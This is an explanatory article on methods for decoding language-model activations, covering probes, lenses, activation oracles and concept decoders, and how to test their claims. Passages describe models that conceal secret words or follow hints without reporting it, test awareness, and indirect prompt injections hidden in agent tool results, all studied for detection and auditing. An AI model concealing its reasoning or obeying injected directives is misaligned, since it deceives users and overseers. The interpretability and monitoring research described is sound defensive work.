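# Decoding a language model's activations into testable predictions of its reasoning

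## What does it mean to decode a model's activations?

A large language model turns input text into output text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Activations carry information the model has computed so far, but a person who prints one sees only a few thousand decimals. Decoding an activation means turning it into something a person can use, such as a score (a 0.8 probability that the coming answer is wrong) or a sentence ("the user seems to be a beginner"). A decoder is any method that does this, and the target model is the language model whose activations the decoder takes as input.

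It has become fairly easy to get a fluent sentence out of an activation, but much harder to find out whether that sentence describes the target model's own state. This is because a decoder can produce a correct and sensible sentence in several ways that have little to do with what the model is computing.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the token's existing vector.

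Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

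where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the layer receives it and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Unrolled over all the layers, the stream equals the original token vectors plus everything that any layer has written since.

For most decoders, an activation is the value of $h_\ell$ at one token position. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a 96-layer model yields 96,000 of these vectors, and in large models each can have tens of thousands of entries, so users must first choose which layers and positions to decode. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

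### What an activation can hold that the text does not

At each step the model outputs one token, but the vector behind that token can hold far more information. Elhage and colleagues observed that the initial token vectors and the final scoring step mostly involve a small share of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to later layers. What one layer adds stays in the stream until another removes it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also concludes from earlier work that the stream contains more information than the next-token predictions reveal.

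Some of that content reaches the page later. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an arithmetic problem in which a rigged tool returned 492. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, nevertheless gave the correct answer, 491, and the decoded activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied. Other content hardly ever reaches the page. For *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers used models trained to withhold a secret word. The word turned up in the text of 3 of 384 transcripts, yet a decoder could recover it some of the time from activations at the tokens of the user's question, before the model had written anything. (A transcript is the whole written record: the prompt, the reply, and any chain of thought,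 which is the reasoning a model writes out on its way to an answer.)

A fixed model always computes the same activations from the same text, so an activation adds no information to the text and the weights taken together. But it gives the result of a computation that nobody can carry out by reading the transcript. In the secret-word case, training had put the word into the weights, and the question gave no clue to what it was.

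### Three kinds of claim

In an invented example, a researcher asks a target model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn or (D) Mars. The right answer is (B), but a sentence above the question states that an expert chose (C). Before the model writes anything, the researcher takes the activation at the last token of the prompt and runs a decoder on it, which outputs "it will answer (C) because of the expert".

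Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran experiments using questions with a hint of nearly this form. The models followed the hint far more often than they reported doing so.

The decoder's short sentence contains claims of three kinds, which Denamganaï (2026) distinguishes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*: claims about the conversation the model was given, claims about what the activation alone determines, and claims about the model's processing as a whole, including its plans and intentions. The claim that the prompt mentions an expert who chose (C) is about the input, and anyone can check it by reading the prompt. The claim that this particular activation encodes the expert's choice is about the activation. The claims that the model is going to answer (C) and that the expert is the reason are about the process, and rereading the prompt will not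 confirm either of them.

Denamganaï makes the difference exact with a definition of what an observation settles. Let $\pi$ stand for one run of the model (its weights, its input and its computation), let $A(\pi)$ be the set of claims true of that run, and let $X(\pi)$ be whatever a monitor gets to see of it. Then the claims settled by seeing $x$ are those that hold in every run that would have looked the same:

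$$A_X(x) = \bigcap \{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

Adding activations to the transcript can therefore improve a monitor only on claims that the transcript leaves open. It can't help with a question such as "does the prompt mention an expert?", because the transcript already contains the answer. A decoder that is given only an activation may even do worse on such a question than a monitor that reads the transcript, because the activation may not keep every detail of the input.

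Decoders are hard to evaluate because the claims that are easy to check are the ones nobody needs a decoder for, and accuracy on those claims does not establish accuracy on the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model suspected that it was being tested, but they concede that the model's true belief is unobservable. They instead changed the situation in ways that should raise or lower the suspicion, and checked whether the decoder's output changed accordingly.

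### What makes a prediction testable

More generally, we can check a claim about the process by deriving a prediction from it. The prediction is testable if it is stated before the outcome is known, specific enough to be wrong, and scored against a baseline.

"It will answer (C)" does well on the first two counts because the model has not answered yet and three of the four possible answers would refute the claim. None of the four answers would refute "The model is weighing the expert's opinion."

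Testing the explanation "because of the expert" requires editing the prompt as well as waiting for the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, note that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly. They instead test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model does when the prompt changes. Each of their test items is a claim that a given edit will shift how often a behaviour occurs. They count the claim as true if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points over repeated samples, and as false if it moves by 15 or less. For the planet question, one could delete the expert's sentence and see whether the (C) answers mostly disappear. A sharper test would be to have the expert choose (D), since the model's answers should also move to (D) if the expert is driving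 them.

Suppose the model follows the expert on 70 of 100 such questions (again an invented figure). A transcript-only baseline that always predicts the expert's letter would get 70 right without using any activations. Compared with that baseline, a decoder that gets 72 right has shown almost nothing, even though 72 per cent is well above chance on a four-way choice. The decoder can add the most on the 30 questions where the model doesn't follow the expert, because there the obvious guess from the text is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends further controls that take little effort, such as shuffling the labels or permuting the inputs. It also recommends that researchers state whether their evidence supports one explanation or a whole class of them.

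A post-hoc explanation lacks these safeguards. If the decoder outputs a paragraph that mentions the expert, Saturn, Jupiter and some uncertainty, and the model then answers (C), a reader can easily pick out the expert and Saturn and conclude that the model deferred. If the model had answered (B), the reader could have used the same paragraph to argue that it saw through the hint. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns against explanations that redescribe behaviour and can't be refuted, and asks for clear criteria of success and failure. As a precaution, Eftekharizadeh fixed every estimator, control and decision rule before reading the data that would confirm or refute his claims, and analysed each held-out test set once.

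### Being right without reading the reasoning

Even if the prediction comes true and the model answers (C), the decoder may have produced its sentence without any access to the model's reasoning.

The decoder may have copied the prompt. The expert's sentence comes a few tokens before the position where the activation is read, and attention carries information from it forward. A decoder that recovers and paraphrases those words will produce "(C)" and "the expert" regardless of what the model is about to do. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises this concern about verbalizers, which are language models trained to describe an activation's content in words. On the paper's feature-extraction tasks, a baseline given only the input text matched or beat them.

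A verbalizer also has knowledge from its own training text, which quite possibly includes accounts of language models deferring to authority. Given only a faint sign that the prompt contains a multiple-choice question and an expert, it could guess that the model defers to the expert, as a person who knows chatbots might.

Other decoders are fitted to labelled examples. The simplest is the linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A probe fitted to thousands of hinted questions, each labelled with the model's eventual answer, may learn the rule "name the expert's letter". In that case the activation supplies only the content of the prompt, and the probe itself has learned to get from hint to answer. Barez and colleagues describe a check called a control task, in which researchers fit the same kind of probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the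 true ones. If the probe scores 90 per cent on the true labels and 85 per cent on random ones, the high score mostly reflects the probe's flexibility. The check does not catch every shortcut. A probe that relies on "name the expert's letter" would still do much better on true labels than on random ones, because the rule describes a real regularity.

A verbalizer's output can also have the right theme but false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements in their decoder's output were usually related to the input text. For example, the output for a passage on Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. In the planet example, the activation might convey only that an authority has endorsed one of the options, and the verbalizer might add a letter to produce a fluent sentence. A randomly chosen letter would be right a quarter of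 the time.

The last possibility is the hardest to exclude, because the decoder has read the activation correctly. The expert's choice is encoded there, but the model does not use it. The model may have mixed up Saturn and Jupiter, and would have answered (C) without the expert. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives an example. Linear probes could identify a model's hidden concept even while the model worked on unrelated tasks, and the paper treats this as a persistent trace, without implying that the concept helped to solve them. Eftekharizadeh describes a chain of steps, none of which guarantees the next. A variable can be present in the activations without having an effect that researchers can attribute to particular components. Even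 if it has such an effect, altering those components may not change the output in a way specific to the variable. And even if the output does change in that way, this does not prove that the model ordinarily relies on the variable.

These possibilities can also combine, with the letter copied from the prompt and the "because" supplied by the verbalizer's general knowledge.

The model's written reasoning does not settle the matter, because a chain of thought that never mentions the expert is equally consistent with a model that ignored the hint and one that followed it without mentioning it. Accuracy alone does not settle it either, since a copier, a good guesser and a probe that has learned the task would also have produced (C).

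## What can a simple probe forecast before the model answers?

For the planet question, the simplest output a decoder could give is the probability that the model is about to answer (C). A linear probe gives this probability. The probe has very few parts, so it is fairly easy to see how a forecast can come true for the wrong reason.

### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Given an activation $h$, the probe computes

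$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, then adds the products and the constant $b$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88.

To find the weights, researchers run the target model on many prompts and save the activation at one layer and one token position. They let the model finish and label each case $y = 1$ if the outcome of interest occurred and $y = 0$ if it didn't. An optimiser then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

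$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

which grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. A cruder method needs no optimiser: average the activations for each outcome and use the difference between the two averages as $w$. The same recipe serves for any property that somebody can label, deception included.

A probe with 4,000 weights can nearly always fit 500 training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its score on held-out examples counts as evidence. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fitted each probe on 80 per cent of the data, tested it on the other 20 per cent, and penalised large weights to discourage memorising.

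Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the probe gets right at some cut-off, usually $p = 0.5$. It can be misleadingly high when one outcome is rare. If a model gets 10 questions in 100 wrong, a probe that always forecasts "right" is 90 per cent accurate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The probe that always forecasts "right" has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

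AUROC only measures ranking, though, and a user still has to pick a cut-off. Suppose that at the chosen cut-off, a probe catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the probe will raise about 55 false alarms for every attack it catches.

### Forecasting the final answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the model's answer at the last token before its chain of thought, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each pair of model and task, they computed $w$ as a difference of averages on 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. They shuffled whether (A) or (B) meant "yes", so the probe had to forecast the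 content of the answer rather than its letter.

The results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five, show the pattern:

| Task | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with chain of thought | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social judgement | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the model gains from writing out its reasoning, the worse the probe's forecast before it starts, as one would expect if the model works out its answers to the deduction problems while writing. Over all 20 pairs of model and task, 14 probes scored above 0.9, none of them on logical deduction. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit the pattern, since its chain of thought did not help with deduction at all, yet the probe scored only 0.688. Each score comes from the layer that did best on the test questions,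 which probably inflates it a little.

The probe for the anachronism questions forecasts Gemma 2 9B's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The model was right on 87.8 per cent of these questions, so a probe that always output the correct answer would get an AUROC of about 0.88 (assuming that the mistakes fall evenly on "yes" and "no"). The actual probe got 0.999. The wording of a question may still reveal which mistake a model will make, and then a classifier fitted to the text alone could forecast many of the same answers. Beating this transcript-only baseline is therefore a harder test than beating the chance AUROC of 0.5.

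Cox and colleagues also checked whether the models needed their written reasoning. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 pairs. But an answer that a probe can forecast can still change. On the anachronism task, a chain of thought rewritten to support the wrong answer changed more than half of the answers in every model.

They then steered the models by adding a vector to the activations while the model wrote. Adding the probe's vector $w$ flipped answers more often than adding an equally long vector at right angles to it. The written reasoning sometimes changed to match the new answer. One steered model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

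Multi-step arithmetic looks very different. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, sizes that Cox and colleagues also used, on 200 school mathematics problems. The models had to answer after each step of their reasoning, with the remaining steps cut off. Of the problems they eventually solved, fewer than 5 per cent had the right answer after the first step. Because this test measures behaviour, it can't rule out that the activations contained the answer before the models could output it. Still, it is a good reason not to extend the yes/no result to reasoning in general.

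*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) makes clear that forecasting whether an answer will be right is a separate problem from finding out when the model settles on one, since a model can settle early on a wrong answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can forecast correctness from the first few tokens of reasoning. A probe could detect that a problem is hard and forecast failure without any information about how this particular attempt is going. The researchers balanced their sample by difficulty to control for this, and the probes still forecast correctness.

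*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a probe that tracks commitment during reasoning. It takes the activation at the end of each sentence and classifies the sentence as no guess, an intermediate guess or the final guess. The probe is not strictly linear, because it has an extra nonlinear step. It uses only a window of recent sentences because pooling the whole history would introduce a position bias, and the probe could then learn that final guesses come late without detecting commitment.

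### Reading activations as words

A probe covers only the property that somebody has labelled. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no labels. To score the vocabulary, a model rescales its final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The logit lens does the same to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

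The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the user reads the highest ones. This works reasonably well in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a late activation already has nearly the same format as the final one. In early layers the results are mostly noise.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference in format with what they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It inserts one matrix per layer, so that $J_\ell h_\ell$ takes the place of $h_\ell$ in the formula:

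$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position $t$ affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text. The average identifies the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, regardless of the current context.

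Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens ranks "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's component along the "spider" direction with one along "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The output changed to "6". They repeated the swap on 50 similar two-step prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category. The output matched the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

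Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier (the median) than swapping the numbers directly, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "ant" direction just carried a bit of "6" with it, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

In one example, the model completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the next line, which it then ended with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" in the activations changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending was already shaping the words that led up to it. This is a single couplet, and it doesn't show how often models plan this way.

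Gurnee and colleagues also compared several lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word. The J-lens recovered that word most reliably on every set, though its lead over the plain logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens, an older variant fitted to match the model's final output, did worst. It tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens produces lists that are close to meaningless. Its lists also don't show how words relate to each other, as with "spider", "legs" and "eight". A word can also rank highly in tasks where swapping it changes nothing.

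A more basic limit is that the lens reads out only single tokens. It has one direction per vocabulary entry, so "blackmail" can surface only as the fragment "black", which would equally suit "black hole" or "black coffee". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the readout to whole phrases with a method named Concept Lens. The method takes promising fragments from an existing lens and has the model complete them into candidate phrases, given the original prompt. It then inserts each candidate into a fixed text, which contains an instruction to keep the phrase in mind followed by "The capital of France is Paris". Subtracting the usual background from the activations over that neutral sentence gives a vector for the phrase. The method translates this vector to the layer of interest and scores the phrase by how closely the vector's direction matches that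 of the original activation.

Gong and colleagues tested five models on 2,400 fill-in prompts each. The intended phrase reached the top ten 36.6 per cent of the time with the J-lens as the starting point and 54.5 per cent with the R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. The figure was 21.7 per cent with a method that used a fixed list of phrases. Most failures happened because the right phrase was never a candidate. When the researchers added it by hand, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases.

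The candidate stage relies on the text. Given the original prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9 per cent of the time without any activation. To test whether the scoring stage uses the activation, Gong and colleagues held the candidates fixed and changed only the activation. The ranking shifted towards the phrase that belonged to the new activation. Swapping one phrase's vector for another's also put the new answer in the model's top ten and removed the old one in 16 to 59 per cent of trials, depending on the model and the lens. Random vectors of the same size did so in fewer than 2 per cent.

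### A probe for injected instructions

A probe outputs a number rather than a word, as a lens does. Researchers name what the number measures after the probe's training labels, which may not describe what the probe picked up.

AI agents are language models that act through tools such as email or web search. An attacker can hide instructions in the material a tool returns, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, through simulated agent tasks. They took the activation just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had generated anything. They labeled each activation 1 if the latest tool result contained an injected attack, whether or not the agent then obeyed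 it.

They fitted the probes on 8 combinations of task environment, attack and system instructions, and tested them on 16 in which all three were new. The best layer in each model gave an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. They state that they picked the best layer on the test data. That layer was the 2nd of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and the 38th of 78 in GLM-5.2. The early peak in Qwen3.5-9B suggests that fairly shallow features of the text are enough for the forecast in that model.

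The probe detects a property of the input. When Dong and colleagues fed Qwen3-8B transcripts from other models, its probe did about as well as those models' own probes, so the score contains little information specific to the acting model. It also doesn't forecast the agent's behaviour. In the hardest settings, attacks on an undefended Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time. The probe was still useful as a trigger, because inserting a short piece of cautionary reasoning whenever it fired cut that figure to 2.9 per cent.

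Dong and colleagues point out that a high AUROC shows that the activations contain something predictive of an attack, but not which feature the probe reads. To narrow down the candidates, they wrote 128 descriptions of possible features, including 32 controls unrelated to injection. For each description, they inserted a two-option question at the start of the model's reasoning and recorded the probability of the option that affirmed the description. They scored the description as $\sqrt{\alpha\gamma}$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the rank correlation between those probabilities and the probe's scores, and $\gamma$ is how well the probabilities predict an attack (0 at chance, 1 if perfect).

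The description "Prompt-injection risk is present" did not rank first in any of the eight models, and it ranked 87th in Gemma-4-31B. The top description for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." If those probes detect such directives, they might also flag a harmless document that asks for replies in French. The highest score for any description in any model was 0.706, so even the top descriptions are partial matches, and they depend on the models' own answers to the inserted questions.

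### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe fitted to hinted questions can learn to output the letter the expert suggested, and researchers then credit the target model with something the probe computed. Refitting the probe on random labels, known as a control task, helps measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, when researchers mostly used probes to find grammar in language models. They gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. No language model could have worked out these labels in advance, so a probe could get them right in new sentences only if it recognised the word and had memorised its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

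The labels must be consistent because, if a new coin toss set the label for each example, no probe could beat chance on held-out data and the control could not measure memorising.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to forecast whether a model will answer a quiz question wrongly, using 2,000 questions from 40 topics. For the control task, she tosses a coin for each topic and uses the result to label all of that topic's questions. A small neural network probe scores 86 per cent on the real labels and 81 per cent on the control labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 5 points. A linear probe scores 82 and 60 per cent, a selectivity of 22 points. The linear probe is less accurate, but its accuracy is better evidence about the activations, because the neural network could have scored nearly as well by memorising topics.

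A probe with high selectivity may still use a shortcut based on a real pattern in the data. If the model tends to fail on long questions, for instance, the probe may simply be detecting length. To check for this, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and tests the linear probe on ten new topics, with all the questions cut to a similar length and the multiple-choice options removed. Suppose that always forecasting "wrong" would be 55 per cent accurate on these questions. If the probe's accuracy drops from 82 per cent to 56, it had learned a surface cue. If it drops only to 79, its success did not depend on length or format.

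Dong and colleagues used the gap between training and new settings as a warning sign of this kind. With few training examples, the Qwen3-8B probe did well on the settings it had seen but lagged on new ones, and the gap narrowed as they added data. The probe also reached 0.965 on attacks from two other benchmarks, and a version fitted only on English transcripts reached 0.940 on Chinese ones, so it probably doesn't depend on a particular template or English phrase. But it may be responding to directives in general rather than to attacks, because injected attacks contain directives in both languages and in every benchmark, and a transfer test exposes only the cues that differ between the training and test data. Checking this would require tool results that contain a harmless directive and no attack.

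## How are language models trained to answer questions about activations?

A researcher who has fitted a probe to detect injected instructions has to collect new labels and fit another probe to find out whether the model represents the user as a beginner. Language models can already answer arbitrary questions about text, so several groups have tried to get them to answer arbitrary questions about activations. This is difficult because ordinary training never gives a language model activations as input.

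### From untrained models to question-answer pairs

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) found that a model can answer some questions about activations without extra training. They run the target model on a prompt and save the activation at one token and layer. Then they run a model, usually the same one, on a different prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X". When this second run reaches a chosen layer, they replace the activation at X with the saved one and let the model continue writing. SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) also inserts activations into a second prompt.

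Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers and had the model describe each one. The descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. On twelve factual and commonsense tasks, the method beat trained probes on six and roughly matched them on five.

The second prompt contains none of the original text, so only the inserted activation can carry information from that text into the answer. But the layers after the insertion point can add information of their own. Suppose someone inserts an activation for France into "The capital of X is" and the model writes "Paris". The activation may have encoded Paris, or the later layers may have retrieved it during the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the activation with the help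 of the later layers.

Models that haven't been trained to answer questions about activations are also unreliable at it. In a test from *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026), researchers averaged the activations over a document and inserted the result into a prompt for Qwen3-4B. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. A prompt that only introduced a scientific abstract worked better, but the signal was weak and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. One likely reason is that the model's training included nothing like an inserted activation. Barez and colleagues describe training on the decoding task as the remedy.

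In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer questions about activations. They put an instruction before a user's message, ran the target model on both, and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. Then they inserted activations from the user's message into a copy of the target model and fine-tuned the copy to answer the questions. They call this data pseudo-labelled. Each answer describes the instruction the model received, and the method relies on the assumption that the activations encode that instruction.

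### Activation oracles

Pan and colleagues' method became the starting point for Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. They wanted a verbalizer that could answer questions very unlike those in its training data, and they trained one for each of four target models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. (The details below are for the first three. The Haiku version differs in several respects.)

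An oracle starts as a copy of its target model. Karvonen and colleagues leave the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights. For the planet question, a researcher could take the activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, from layer 18, and give the oracle this query:

> Layer 18: ? ? ? Which answer is the assistant about to give?

The three question marks before the question are placeholders. The oracle never receives the text of the original prompt. Once its second layer has run, it adds one saved activation $v_i$ to its own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

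$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction rescales $v_i$ to length 1, and the factor $\lVert h_i \rVert$ then gives it the same length as the activation already there. This puts vectors from different layers, which can differ greatly in length, on one scale. It also means the oracle receives only the direction of each activation, so anything the target model encodes in the length is lost.

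Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting at the second layer, the oracle's own activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Kind of data | Examples | Typical question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A model that was shown the instructions |
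| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which ten tokens came before this? | The text itself |

The first kind reuses Pan and colleagues' dataset. In some examples, the activations come only from the user's message or the reply, so the oracle must answer questions about an instruction without activations from the instruction's own tokens.

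The classification questions cover properties such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a text mentions a given place. For two thirds of them, the oracle receives a single activation from one of the last few tokens. Karvonen and colleagues limited the input because an oracle given activations from the whole sequence could answer many of these questions by text inversion. For example, it could reconstruct the words of a film review and judge the sentiment from them.

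Context prediction needs no labels. Karvonen and colleagues pick a random stretch of web text or chat logs, give the oracle one or more consecutive activations from it, and have the oracle produce the tokens just before or just after them. The paper gives the maximum length as 20 tokens in one place and 50 in another. The answer never includes the tokens at the chosen positions, so recovering those tokens is not enough.

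Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all three kinds of data. For a question $q$, activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and a correct answer with tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, q,\, v_1, \dots, v_K)$$

which falls as the oracle gives each correct token a higher probability. The whole process took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

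This loss rewards a correct answer however the oracle arrives at it. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives an example in a summary of the project. A target model's activation may encode several clues about a user even though the model never inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on questions about users could combine those clues and answer "Irish". The answer would be correct, but the inference would have happened in the oracle rather than in the target model. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it can only compute a weighted sum.

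### What more varied data adds

Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained copy of each model with oracles trained on hidden instructions only, on hidden instructions plus classification, and on all three kinds of data. Training on all three kinds gave the best result in ten of twelve comparisons, each of which used one target model and one test. In the other two, its result was within the margin of error of the best.

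One test used models that had learned invented biographies, including each person's favourite food and sport. The prompt contained only a name, so an oracle could not find the answer by recovering the prompt's text. With the open-weight models, the oracles' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent with the full mixture. The target models answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what those models could report. With Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles reached 35 per cent, but the mixture made no measurable difference.

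Adding a dataset increases both the variety and the number of training examples, and a further experiment on Qwen3-8B separated these effects. One oracle trained on 400,000 examples of hidden instructions and classification. A second trained on the same number, but with 60 per cent of them from context prediction. The second did better on most measures, although it had seen far fewer labelled questions. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so both variety and quantity seem to help, at least in this model.

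The main evaluation consists of four auditing tasks on fine-tuned models. In three of them, the goal is to uncover something the model has learned to keep secret. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, before fine-tuning. They matched or beat the best earlier white-box methods, which use a model's internals, on all four tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. The exception was a task in which the target model follows a hidden, encoded instruction; clever prompting worked better there. On the secret-keeping tasks, the oracles' lead over white-box methods ranged from 59 versus 52 per cent to 21 versus 4 per cent.

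For the fourth task, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad financial, medical or sporting advice. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a harmless prompt, and an AI agent used the oracle's descriptions to try to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent averaged 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as with an earlier method based on the same differences. A score of 2 means the agent roughly identified the subject, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its subject, so there may have been little more to find.

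The ICML 2026 abstract of *Activation Oracles* concludes that varied training gives a model a general ability to verbalize information about activations. Four auditing tasks and a few simpler tests are fairly weak evidence that this ability is general, and later controls that withhold or swap the activation exposed cases where oracles fail. Karvonen and colleagues themselves report that the oracles often guess wrongly, and that they don't express doubt because nothing in their training rewards it.

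### Predictive Concept Decoders

If an oracle answers "(C), because of the expert", nobody can see which part of the activation led to that answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tried to fix this with a two-part system for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An encoder reduces each activation to a short list of active concepts. A copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter then receives only that list and the question, and produces the answer.

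For the activation $h_i$ at token $i$, the encoder computes

$$\tilde{h}_i = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h_i + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

$W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has 32,768 rows, and each row is a direction that stands for one concept. Multiplying $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ by the activation and adding the constants $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives one score per concept. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ then converts the remaining scores back into a vector of the original size, which Huang and colleagues insert into the answering module. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts can't be tailored to a particular answer and have to be useful for many different questions.

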